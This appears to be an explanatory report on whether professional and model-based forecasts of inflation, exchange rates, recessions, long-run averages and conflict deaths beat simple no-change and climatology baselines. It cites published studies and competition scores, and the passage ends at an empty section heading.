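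Private forecasters predict inflation at least as well as the Fed staff. *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (Chudik and Martínez García, 2026) compares the staff's forecasts of inflation over the next four quarters with those from Blue Chip, a survey of private economists. Before the pandemic, the average squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for a simple average of the two forecasts. The small gain from averaging implies that the two forecasts typically differed by only about half a percentage point and that most of their error was shared.

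In the euro area, the evidence for skill is weaker still. Profumo (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area*, scored the European Central Bank's survey of about 60 institutions on growth, inflation and unemployment one, two and five years ahead. In the surveys from 2002 to 2010, the professionals did not generally beat no-change forecasts or autoregressions, and sometimes looked worse. No-change forecasts did best of the three, especially at long lead times. The survey did better after the 2008 crisis than before.

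This is weak evidence of a lack of skill, because Profumo had only 35 surveys. The surveys span less than nine years, so the five-year forecasts cover fewer than two separate five-year periods.

### Revised data and nowcasts

Statistics offices revise economic data for years, while a weather station's thermometer readings rarely change much once recorded. Profumo cites euro-area GDP growth in the third quarter of 2002, which statisticians first put at 0.83% and later at 1.24%. They also revised the unemployment rate for November 2002 from 8.41% to 8.86%.

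Data revisions can make a comparison unfair. If an economist runs a simple rule on today's database, the rule uses figures that nobody had at the time, and it may then beat forecasters who had to work with the first estimates. Stark avoided this by using the Philadelphia Fed's stored snapshots of old data, so that each rule used only data available to the survey's participants. Chang and Hanson ran their baselines on both revised data and the data available at the time.

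The measured accuracy of growth forecasts also depends on which version of the official figures they are compared with. The survey's root-mean-square error for growth in the current quarter was 1.40 percentage points against the first official estimate, 1.68 against the estimate a quarter later, and 1.92 against the figures available in 2010. For inflation, the choice of version made almost no difference.

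Revisions affect relative accuracy less, because they also make the simple rules less accurate. For current-quarter growth, the ratio of the survey's error to the no-change forecast's error rose from 0.68 with the first estimate to 0.79 with the 2010 figures. The ratio to the autoregression's error rose from 0.81 to 0.91, so the survey lost about half of its lead over that rule. Reporting only one version of the data can therefore shift the result quite a lot.

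Forecasters can also look careless in hindsight, because patterns in their errors are often visible only afterwards. Earlier studies found that the survey's growth forecasts did not make full use of public information about monetary policy. Croushore (2025) found that it would have been difficult for a researcher to use that information to improve the forecasts with the data available at the time.

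A forecast of the current quarter, or nowcast, raises a related problem. The survey's participants reply around the middle of the quarter, when they already know the first month's unemployment rate and interest rates. They therefore have one of the three monthly figures that make up the quarterly average, which a rule based only on earlier quarters does not use.

Stark measured how much this matters by giving the autoregression the monthly figures as well. For current-quarter unemployment, the survey's ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.85, and its skill score fell from 0.64 to 0.27. For the bond rate, the ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.79, and the survey's lead disappeared one quarter ahead. Much of the apparent foresight in short-range forecasts comes from having more recent data. Those data are still useful to someone who needs to know the current state of the economy, but a fair baseline should include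 them too.

### Why no-change is hard to beat for inflation

For much of the twentieth century, economists forecast inflation with the Phillips curve, the tendency of prices to rise faster when unemployment is low. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian compared several models based on the curve with a simple no-change rule, that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. From the mid-1980s to the end of the 1990s, the models were no more accurate than the rule. Profumo cites this result as one reason to use the no-change rule as a baseline.

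James Stock and Mark Watson replied in 2007 that inflation forecasts had become more accurate but less skillful. Errors had shrunk since the mid-1980s because inflation had become less volatile, but Phillips-curve models had lost most of their advantage over simple rules.

They explained this with a model in which inflation is the sum of a slowly moving trend and temporary noise. The best forecast in that model is an average of past inflation in which the weights shrink by a constant factor with each quarter further back. The factor was about 0.28 up to 1983 and about 0.66 from 1984. (Breitung and Knüppel, who borrow both values for simulations, attach them to the opposite periods.)

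With a factor of 0.28, the latest quarter gets 72% of the weight, so an average over the past year reacts too slowly. With a factor of 0.66, the latest quarter gets 34%, and the last four together get 81%. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule was therefore close to the best possible use of past inflation in the years they studied, but it would have worked poorly in the 1970s.

Stock and Watson later found that Phillips-curve models beat simple rules in some episodes, mostly when unemployment was far from its normal level. These models can be worth keeping even if their average skill is near zero, as long as the forecaster can tell when such an episode has begun.

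For inflation, the ratio of the Survey of Professional Forecasters' error to that of the no-change rule was 1.01 three quarters ahead and 0.94 four quarters ahead, and Stark could not distinguish either from a tie. The no-change rule there repeats a single quarter's inflation, and an average over the past year would presumably have been harder to beat.

### The surge of 2021–2023 and after

Starting in 2021, US inflation rose to its highest level in 40 years, and most forecasters missed it. *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, a Chicago Fed paper by Gourio and Sarma (2025), found that the average error was about three times larger in 2020–24 than before the pandemic for each of three groups: households, professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's policymakers.

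That large drop in accuracy need not mean a large drop in skill, because the simple rules also became less accurate. Consumer price inflation over the previous 12 months was 0.1% in June 2015, and then 1.0%, 1.6%, 2.9% and 1.6% in the following Junes. From June 2020 to June 2024 it was 0.6%, 5.4%, 9.1%, 3.0% and 3.0%. Forecasting each June's figure by repeating the previous June's would have produced an average error of 1.0 percentage points in 2016–2019 and about three times that, 3.1 points, in 2020–2024.

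One month a year is a crude sample. The no-change forecast was almost five points too low in 2021, when inflation rose, and six points too high in 2023, when it fell. A constant forecast of 2%, the Federal Reserve's target, would have been seven points too low in 2022 but within about one point in 2023 and 2024. Forecasters who expected inflation to return to normal were wrong for two years and then right, so their measured skill depends heavily on when the scoring period ends.

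Forecasters also missed a smaller shock in 2026. In February the Survey of Professional Forecasters put second-quarter consumer price inflation at an annual rate of 2.7%. American and Israeli strikes on Iran then raised energy prices (Mortgage Professional America, *Inflation forecast nearly doubles to 6%, raising pressure on mortgage rates*, 2026). By May the forecast for the same quarter was 6.0%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). Economic models cannot predict a military strike, and a no-change forecast would also have missed the rise in inflation.

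The forecasters did better on the third quarter. In May they expected inflation to fall back to 3.0%, and they lowered that to 2.3% in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). If 2.3% is about right, the May forecast was 0.7 points too high, while repeating the second quarter's 6.0% would have been 3.7 points too high. The forecasters had recognised that the jump in energy prices was temporary, which a rule that repeats the latest quarter cannot do.

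## How do forecasts of exchange rates, recessions and distant decades fare?

Economists have struggled since the 1980s to beat a no-change forecast of exchange rates, and they miss nearly all recessions a year ahead. For averages over the next 25 years, the methods with a good record are simple variants of no-change and climatology forecasts. Exchange rates are hard to forecast because they already reflect most of what traders can foresee, recessions because they are rare and come with little warning, and 25-year averages because 150 years of data contain only a few separate 25-year spans.

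### Models that knew the future and still lost

After the main industrial countries let their currencies float in 1973, economists built models to explain exchange rates by the differences between two countries' money supplies, incomes, interest rates and expected inflation, and sometimes by their trade balances. The models fitted data from the 1970s fairly well.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three exchange rate models on months outside the data used to estimate them. They estimated each model on data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's value up to 12 months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time through June 1981, re-estimating each model and forecasting again.

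A model that forecasts exchange rates from interest rates, incomes and other variables needs future values of those variables, so it might fail only because they are hard to predict. Meese and Rogoff ruled out this explanation by giving the models the actual later values. This is like giving a weather forecaster tomorrow's air pressure map and asking only for the temperature.

The models still did worse than the naive baseline. The table gives root-mean-square errors, roughly in percent, for versions that use price levels instead of money supplies. "Best model" is whichever of the three had the lowest error in that cell, which nobody could have known in advance.

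| Dollar against | No-change, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | No-change, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Japanese yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| British pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Average of currencies | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

The no-change forecast beat the model in 35 of 36 comparisons, including those at six months, and tied in the other. For the mark a year ahead, even the best model had a skill score of −0.38. The no-change forecast was also inaccurate, missing the yen by about 18% over a year.

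The test covered less than five years, so the 12-month forecasts overlapped heavily. Meese and Rogoff concluded only that the models were not significantly better than a no-change forecast. A few of the many variants they tried beat it, but rarely for more than one currency or horizon. They suspected that the relationships in the models had shifted during the decade, with two oil shocks and changes in policy, or that the models measured expected inflation badly.

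### Why a currency market leaves little to forecast

If traders agreed that the euro would be 5% more expensive next month, they would buy euros now until the price had risen by about 5%. Next month's movement would then depend on news they had not foreseen.

Some changes in exchange rates can still be predictable. If dollar deposits pay 4% a year and euro deposits pay 2%, investors will hold both only if they expect the euro to gain about 2% over the year, or if one currency is riskier to hold. Monthly changes are typically around 3%, so a forecaster who knew this expected gain of 0.17% a month exactly would have a skill score of about (0.17/3)², or 0.003, against a no-change forecast. In practice, even that is optimistic. The forward rate, the price traders agree on today for later delivery, already includes the interest gap, and it generally did no better than a no-change forecast in Meese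 and Rogoff's test.

Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, argue that beating no-change is therefore too strict a test, because a correct model should have little power to forecast. Their argument starts from a common form of the theory:

rate now = (1 − b) × fundamentals now + b × rate expected next month

"Fundamentals" stands for money supplies, incomes and the like, and b is a number slightly below 1. Rearranging gives

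expected change = ((1 − b)/b) × (rate now − fundamentals now)

If b is 0.98 and the currency is 10% above the level that today's fundamentals alone would justify, the expected change over the next month is only 0.2%. The rate therefore behaves almost like a random walk, even if the fundamentals are easy to predict.

In *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* (2008), Kenneth Rogoff accepted that this might explain why the models forecast badly, but objected that it can't explain why they failed even when given the actual later values of their inputs. A correct model given next month's interest rates and incomes should account for a good part of that month's exchange-rate movement. So the 1983 result combines two failures, one of forecasting and one of explanation, and an efficient market would produce only the first.

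### Claims of skill since 1983

Economists have made more progress in explaining exchange rates than in forecasting them. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2025) model the dollar's exchange rate using inflation, interest rates adjusted for inflation, the US trade balance, and measures of financial stress and of demand for safe dollar assets. From 1999 to 2023, their model accounts for 24–38% of the variance of monthly changes in the dollar's exchange rate against seven currencies. A nearly identical model for 1973–1998 accounts for 5–14%. They also ran a test like Meese and Rogoff's, and by the end of the sample the model beat a no-change forecast for all seven. They attribute the improvement over the earlier period to central banks' credible commitment to low inflation, which made interest rate responses easier to anticipate. The model does poorly for the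 yen and the Swiss franc.

However, this test also uses the same month's values of the explanatory variables. Engel and Wu note in a footnote that the test measures fit, not forecasting. Someone forecasting August's exchange rate at the end of July does not know August's interest rates.

The longest-standing claim of skill in forecasting exchange rates concerns horizons of several years. In 2008, Rogoff considered success beyond two years fairly uncontroversial, and newer studies used measures of global financial risk to forecast the dollar one to five years ahead. Engel and Wu (2023), in *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, checked such results with data from January 1999 to March 2020. They first tried forecasting the change in the exchange rate only from its current level. Over five years, this simple rule accounted for 76% of the variance of changes in the average of nine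 currencies against the dollar, more than any of 13 economic and financial variables did alone.

They then ran the same regressions on 5,000 simulated random walks of the same length, which are unpredictable by construction, and between 6% and 9% of them gave a fit at least as good. A random walk can look predictable in hindsight because every sample has a highest and a lowest point. The rate always fell from the high and rose from the low, which shows up in a regression as a tendency to return to the average. Twenty-one years also contain only four separate five-year periods. In forecasts made without hindsight, only the euro's five-year result was too good to be likely by luck, and one such result among nine currencies is not surprising. With so little data, the tests could also miss real skill, and Engel and Wu do not regard the random walk as proven.

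*Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction* (Filippou, Rapach and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for forecasts one month ahead. They combined ten characteristics of each country, such as inflation and bond yields relative to the United States, with six measures of global conditions, such as currency-market volatility. Letting the effect of each characteristic vary with each condition gave 70 predictors. They averaged the forecasts of a neural network and a regression that shrinks unhelpful weights to zero, and re-estimated both every month using only earlier data. From 1995 to September 2020, the skill score against a no-change forecast was 0.0186 across ten currencies and 0.034 for the pound.

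A skill score of 0.0186 reduces a typical error of 3% to about 2.97%. That is useless to a tourist or an importer, but a currency investor makes many bets, and Filippou and colleagues estimate that the forecasts would have been worth 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points of return a year. Accuracy improved most when markets were turbulent. The main weakness is that the paper, dated August 2026, scores forecasts only up to 2020. Nearly six years of newer exchange rates would have been a good test of a method with so many possible settings.

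Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, objects that Filippou and colleagues changed both the predictors and the method, so nobody can tell which produced the gain. Kılıç applied a machine-learning method with 12,000 constructed features to two standard sets of predictors. It significantly beat the no-change forecast for the Australian dollar, the yen and the Swiss franc with one set, but only for the yen with the other. The average skill score over eight currencies was not above zero at any setting. Two of the three successes are the currencies that Engel and Wu's model explains worst, so the two lines of work hardly support each other.

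Many of these studies use the Clark-West test where a weather forecaster would use the Diebold-Mariano test. Estimating a model's weights adds noise to its forecasts, and the Clark-West test corrects for this because a no-change forecast has no such noise. It therefore tests whether the predictors contain any information, which is easier to show than greater accuracy. Rogoff points to cases in which a model passes the test even though its errors were larger than those of no-change. Filippou and colleagues' forecasts are more accurate than no-change, but only slightly, with a skill score just above zero.

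### How many recessions forecasters saw coming

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, counted how often Consensus Economics' average growth forecast for a country was negative before its output fell. They covered 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of the 1,306 country-years, 153 were recessions, defined as years of negative growth.

The last two columns show a skill score against a baseline of never forecasting a recession, and Peirce's score, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley's tornado forecasts were scored in the same way.

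| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 | Skill against "never" | Peirce's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Forecasts made in the year before a recession have almost no skill by either measure. By April of the recession year, economists' forecasts score about as well on Peirce's measure as Finley's tornado forecasts did, but by then the recession has often begun. The International Monetary Fund did no better, foreseeing six recessions in April of the year before.

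This count is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because a growth forecast is an average over possible outcomes. Someone who sees a 30% chance of −2% growth and a 70% chance of +3% should forecast +1.5%, which is a miss in the table if the recession comes. Recessions occur in only about 12% of country-years, so even a well-informed forecaster would rarely predict negative growth a year ahead. Probabilities of recession would be a better test. When the average forecast in April of the year before was negative, a recession followed in 5 of 13 cases, about three times the usual rate.

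In April of the year before a recession, the average growth forecast was almost six percentage points too high. Forecasters began to lower their numbers around the middle of that year, but in small steps in the same direction, although a forecaster who expects to make another cut next month should make it now. An and colleagues found the same slow adjustment before booms. Forecasters may lack the information to foresee large swings, which is the explanation An and colleagues lean towards, or they may fear for their reputations if they predict a recession that doesn't happen. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to the results.

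### The yield curve

A much simpler rule has a better reputation in the United States. It forecasts a recession within about a year and a half when ten-year government bonds pay less interest than three-month ones. Economists call this an inverted yield curve, because ten-year bonds normally pay more. Each of the eight US recessions between 1969 and 2020 followed an inversion.

The ten-year rate depends on what investors expect short-term rates to be over the next ten years, and the Federal Reserve usually cuts short-term rates in recessions, so an inversion often means that investors expect a downturn. The yield curve is therefore a simple rule but not a naive one, if a naive rule is one that needs no insight, because it reflects the judgement of bond traders. For the current quarter, professional forecasters' probabilities of a US recession have been slightly more accurate than those from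 a formula based on the yield curve, though the margin could be luck. For later quarters, the forecasters have not been more accurate.

The yield curve inverted again in late 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years, but no recession came in 2023 or 2024. Someone who took the signal to mean a 70% chance of recession in a given year got a Brier score of 0.49 for that year, compared with 0.014 for someone who used a base rate of 12%. The rule treats an inversion as a sign of recession, but investors may have correctly expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates without one, because inflation was falling from its peak of 9%.

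A single false alarm matters because the record is so short. The rule became well known only in the late 1980s, so the eight recessions include several that economists already knew about when they adopted it. Of the five inversions since then, four were followed by recessions, in 1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020, and one by no recession in 2023–2024. The pandemic caused the 2020 recession, which bond traders in 2019 can't have foreseen, so a strict count gives three successes in five. That is still far better than the base rate, but five cases are too few to tell whether the true success rate is 40% or 90%.

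The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* pools 153 recessions from 63 countries because recessions accumulate slowly in any single country. The pooled recessions provide less evidence than 153 independent ones would, because 83 of them came during or after the Great Recession of 2008–09 and many had the same cause. If forecasters' errors had an average correlation of 0.1 across recessions, the 153 would contain as much information as about nine independent recessions. The 83 include all five recessions that forecasters foresaw in April of the previous year.

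### Averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years

Governments need economic forecasts for much longer periods, such as the US Social Security Administration's 75-year projections. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested how well simple models make such forecasts, using 136 annual series that mostly begin in the 1870s. The series cover ten quantities, including growth, inflation, interest rates and share returns, each for 7 to 18 countries.

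They did not try to predict a particular year. Each model forecast the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, together with a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. The first forecasts used 48 years of data. Lunsford and West then moved forward a year, repeated the exercise up to the end of the data, and counted how often the outcome fell inside the range. A typical series gave these results:

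| Quantities | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, inflation, share returns and similar | Climatology, treating years as independent | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| | Autoregression | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Interest rates, real exchange rates, investment share | No-change | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| | Autoregression | 55% | 40% | 31% |

The climatological ranges were too narrow because good and bad years come in runs. If inflation has a correlation of 0.62 between successive years, which is typical of these data, the range for a ten-year average should be about 1.8 times as wide as for independent years. An autoregression allows for this. Interest rates drift for decades without a steady average to return to, so their best ranges start from the latest value and widen quickly. In the published version, Lunsford and West (2026) again find reasonably good calibration at 10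 and 25 years, using an autoregression for series like inflation and a no-change forecast for series like interest rates.

At 50 years they found no model well calibrated. Coverage for no-change varied widely across series, with a quarter below 44% and another quarter above 89%, although the overall 78% looks tolerable. Some of this spread is unavoidable because each series contains at most two separate 50-year periods, compared with ten 10-year periods and four 25-year periods. Even a perfect 68% range would contain both outcomes 46% of the time and neither 10% of the time, so these data could hardly have confirmed a good 50-year model if there was one. The low figures for growth and inflation do suggest that the ranges were too narrow, though the countries are far from independent cases because they went through the same wars and depressions.

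### What a calibrated range is good for without skill

The autoregression was well calibrated but had little skill. Lunsford and West scored the ranges with the Winkler score, a proper score that adds the width of the range to a penalty of 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the range. For growth, inflation and similar quantities, the autoregression's score was typically only 1% better than climatology's at both 10 and 25 years. Its ranges contained more of the outcomes than climatology's did, but were about one and a half times as wide. For interest rates and other drifting quantities, the no-change forecast had a skill score against climatology of about 0.48 at 10 years and 0.17 at 25.

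A calibrated range can improve a decision even when the forecaster knows no more about future growth than the historical record shows. Suppose two such forecasters both expect growth to average 2% a year over the next 25 years. One gives a calibrated 68% range of 1% to 3%, and the other gives 1.7% to 2.3%. A pension fund would lose $100 million if growth averaged less than 1%, and it can insure against this for $10 million. The chance of the loss is 16% under the first range, so the insurance is worth buying. It is about 1 in 2,000 under the second, so the fund would go without. Because the first range is calibrated, relying on the second would cost the fund $6 million on average.

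But the fund has to use the right kind of model for the quantity. An autoregression's 25-year ranges for interest rates and similar series contained only 40% of outcomes. No-change ranges for growth and similar series contained 98%, but they were typically 14 times as wide as climatology's, too wide to guide any decision. Lunsford and West sorted the quantities into these two groups partly using the data they scored the forecasts on, and report that sorting the series one by one made no material difference. Their shortest history was 48 years, and with a much shorter one it is hard to tell whether a quantity returns to an average or drifts.

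## Do statistical models of armed conflict beat "no change"?

The best statistical models of armed conflict are more accurate than a no-change forecast, but they barely beat better simple rules. In a competition to forecast war deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, a rule that reuses each place's death counts from the last twelve months was ahead of all 24 entries in February 2025. The models are better at predicting where fighting will continue than where it will start.

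### Why simple rules do well

Most countries are at peace in most months, and wars tend to last. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, report that 87% of country-months (one country in one month) have no conflict deaths. They use the records of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that counts deaths mainly from news reports. The table has the same 87%, but the split within each row is hypothetical:

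| | No deaths next month | Deaths next month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths this month | 850 | 20 | 870 |
| Deaths this month | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

A no-change forecast is right 960 times out of 1,000, and always forecasting peace is right 870 times. A forecaster with no knowledge of why wars start can improve on both by giving a 2.3% chance of deaths after a peaceful month and an 85% chance after a month with deaths. These forecasts have a Brier skill score of 0.68 against the overall base rate but only 0.09 against no-change.

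Conflict researchers often use the ranking measure that Mason prefers for seasonal forecasts, which they call the area under the curve (AUC). Here it is the chance that a case with deaths got a higher forecast than a case without. The forecaster in the example has an AUC of 0.91. But its forecast is always 2.3% for the 870 country-months that begin in peace, so its AUC for predicting onsets is 0.5, the same as guessing. A forecaster can therefore score well over all countries and have no skill at predicting the 20 onsets that matter most for early warning.

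The largest wars also distort the scores. From August 2024 to July 2025, 77 countries (40%) had at least one conflict death, and Ukraine had 57,166, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a forecasting model. A forecast that is 10% off for Ukraine misses by about 476 deaths a month. Under squared error, that miss counts about as much as forecasting zero deaths in 250 new conflicts that each have 30 deaths a month.

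### Forecasting onsets two years ahead

The best-known model of onsets comes from the Political Instability Task Force, which the US government set up in 1995. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, studied civil wars and democratic reversals from 1955 to 2003. Their model uses only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, war in several neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Two years in advance, it distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy.

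Slides by Parus Analytics, the firm of the political scientist Philip Schrodt, describe the Task Force's 80% accuracy as an AUC, which is a different quantity from Finley's 96.6%. If onsets occur in 20 of 1,000 country-years, and a model flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest, it flags 16 onsets and 196 country-years without one, so only 7.5% of its warnings come true. The model scores 0.60 on Peirce's measure, a little better than Finley's tornado forecasts. If its warnings are converted to probabilities, 7.5% for flagged country-years and 0.5% for the others, their skill score against the base rate is 0.04. A government could use such a list to decide which countries to watch, but not to conclude that a war is coming.

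Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model did relatively poorly on more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies that had looked stable, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and point to similar problems with forecasts of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict. If they are right, a model fitted to fifty years of history is at a disadvantage to a rule based on the last year, which adapts automatically.

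Researchers have also argued about whether theory improves forecasts. Blair and Sambanis (2020) reported that a small model based on theories of how disputes escalate forecast civil war onsets better than models with many more variables and no theory. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) reanalysed the data and found the opposite. Much of the disagreement was about whether to smooth the ROC curve before measuring the area under it (the AUC). Blair and Sambanis had smoothed it, and replied that their model did as well as the others or better on a range of measures. An unsmoothed curve rises in steps, one for each onset, so with few onsets the smoothing can change which model wins. If the ranking depends on smoothing, there are probably too few onsets to settle the question. Comparing the models' AUCs also doesn't show how much any of them improves on a base rate.

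### The first VIEWS competition

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, publishes monthly forecasts of conflict deaths up to three years ahead. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run it, and PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) names the British, German and Canadian governments among its users. The VIEWS team has held two competitions.

Most earlier research had forecast whether a place would have conflict at all. In the first competition, described in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022), 15 teams instead forecast changes in the number of deaths. They used data up to August 2020 to forecast October 2020 to March 2021 in Africa, two to seven months ahead. They also forecast January 2017 to December 2019, for which the outcomes were already known. Some teams forecast whole countries, and others forecast grid cells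 about 55 km across.

The organisers measured changes in deaths on a logarithmic scale, which stops the largest wars from dominating the score. On this scale, a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts about as much as a rise from 10 to 100. They scored forecasts by mean squared error and by a new measure, TADDA, which adds a penalty to the absolute error when a forecast gets the direction of change wrong.

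TADDA favoured forecasts near zero. Suppose there is a 70% chance of no change and a 30% chance of a rise of 2 units, so the average change is 0.6. Forecasting 0.6 has an expected absolute error of 0.84, while forecasting zero has 0.60, so a forecaster scores better on absolute error by ignoring the risk of a rise. Squared error reverses the order, with 0.84 for forecasting 0.6 and 1.20 for forecasting zero. TADDA's direction penalty did not fix this. The original version treated zero as both a rise and a fall, so a no-change forecast could never get the direction wrong.

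On TADDA, no-change beat every country-level entry in the six months of real forecasts and every entry on the 2017–2019 data. Two grid-level entries beat no-change at some lead times in the real forecasts. The organisers then wrote a second version of TADDA that penalises a forecast of zero change when violence does change, but no entry beat no-change on that version either on the 2017–2019 data. The independent judges ranked the teams by squared error rather than TADDA.

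The judges found that some models beat no-change on squared error at both the country and the grid level. Hegre and colleagues are less positive in their 2025 article, writing that no-change beats most, but not all, of the models on common measures. The average of all entries was more accurate than a typical entry but not more accurate than the best one. On the three years of past data, errors grew with lead time, as expected, but in the real forecasts most country models did better seven months ahead than two months ahead. This was probably luck, because changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique dominated the scores for those six months.

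### Conflictology

For the 2023/24 competition, the organisers replaced single-number forecasts with probability distributions. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths have the same average, 1.2, but call for different preparations. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, each giving up to 1,000 sample values for every place and month. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast July 2024 to June 2025, three to 14 months ahead. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. The main score was the CRPS, calculated on the number of deaths instead of its logarithm.

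The organisers scored several simple rules too:

- Always zero forecasts no deaths anywhere.
- No-change takes the last known monthly figure and puts a narrow range around it.
- Conflictology treats the place's last twelve monthly figures as twelve equally likely outcomes. The name is a play on climatology, and the rule is a climatology with a very short memory.
- Global history draws its outcomes at random from all countries over the past 20 years.

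Hegre and colleagues give these scores for country-level forecasts, where lower is better:

| Rule | Average CRPS, 2018–2022 | CRPS, 2023 | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| No-change | 54.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Conflictology | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Global history | 56.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

No-change did very badly in 2023. Its score across roughly 190 countries works out to an error of about 130,000 deaths in every month of the year. The likely reason is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray ended with a truce in November 2022, just after the data for the 2023 forecasts stopped. No-change therefore projected the death toll from the last month of a very bloody war onto all twelve months of 2023. Conflictology's skill score against no-change is 0.69 over all six years and 0.09 without 2023, so a model's skill against no-change over this period would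 mostly reflect avoiding this one error.

In 2022 the always-zero forecast beat conflictology, scoring 121.0 to its 124.0 (lower is better). Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the ten largest CRPS values, six of them in 2022, so the six-year averages depend heavily on two wars.

The organisers added the conflictology baseline after the competition had started, on the judges' advice, and left it out of the official scoring because the teams had not known about it. That was fair to the teams, but the baseline did not depend on hindsight, because one team, Drauz and Becker, had built its entry on the same idea from the start.

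According to PRIO, conflictology led the rankings for the real forecasts at both the country and the grid level by February 2025, though these rankings covered only part of the year. The closest entry at the country level was the model in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), by Randahl and Vegelius. A Markov model sorts country-months into states, such as peace and war, and estimates how often countries move from one to another. The table of 1,000 country-months above is a very simple Markov model.

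Conflictology was easier to beat in forecasts for 2018–2023. A University of Turin entry that used a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) had a better average CRPS for countries than any of the simple rules, but a worse logarithmic score than conflictology.

### A grid-level model against five simple rules

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published comparison and covers 13,110 grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. It uses ensembles of decision trees in two steps. The first estimates the chance that a cell will have any deaths in a given month, and the second estimates the number of deaths if there are any. Each forecast consists of 1,000 sample values. If the chance of any deaths is 5%, 50 of those values come from the second step and the other 950 are zeros. The inputs include past conflict, geography,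 population and climate, and each lead time has a separate model.

Conflictology does badly for single cells because fighting often moves a few kilometres, so the organisers added a version that also uses the last twelve months of the neighbouring cells. The last column of the table compares the model with whichever of the two simple rules did better that year.

| Year | Model's CRPS | Always zero | Conflictology with neighbours | Skill score |
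|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.10 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.05 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.04 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.004 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 0.003 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 0.04 |

Over the six years combined, the model's skill score is 0.80 against no-change, 0.14 against ordinary conflictology, and 0.03 against each of the two rules in the table.

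The advantage is small but probably real. The model had a better CRPS than all five simple rules in all six years, and by chance alone it would beat a given rule every year only once in 64 tries. Mittermaier and colleagues tuned the model on data up to October 2017, which limits the influence of hindsight, although they could see the later outcomes while designing the method. They also simulated how the CRPS changes when a forecaster misses more of the violent cells. Based on that simulation, the model's lead over the best simple rule is equivalent to finding about three or four more of every 100 violent cell-months.

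Most of the model's larger lead on the logarithmic score, about 0.08 against 0.86 for conflictology, comes from how the score counts samples. To avoid infinite penalties, the competition sorts the samples into 11 ranges of deaths and adds one imaginary sample to each range. If all 1,000 of the model's samples are zero, the forecast probability of zero becomes 1,001/1,011, or 99%. Conflictology has only twelve samples, so its probability becomes 13/23, or 57%, and it receives a heavy penalty in every peaceful cell. When Hegre and colleagues stretch the twelve values to 1,000 samples, conflictology scores 0.09, which leaves the model ahead by a much smaller and more believable margin.

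Mittermaier and colleagues report that their model ranked first among all grid-level contributions in the real forecasts for 2024–25. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so the ranking doesn't show whether their model was more accurate than Conflictology.

These yearly scores average over lead times from three to 14 months, so they can't show how far ahead conflict can be predicted. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a model against VIEWS's own forecasts, uses six-month test periods on the grounds that twelve months "likely exceeds" the limit of reliable prediction. It doesn't measure that limit.

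### Where fighting continues and where it starts

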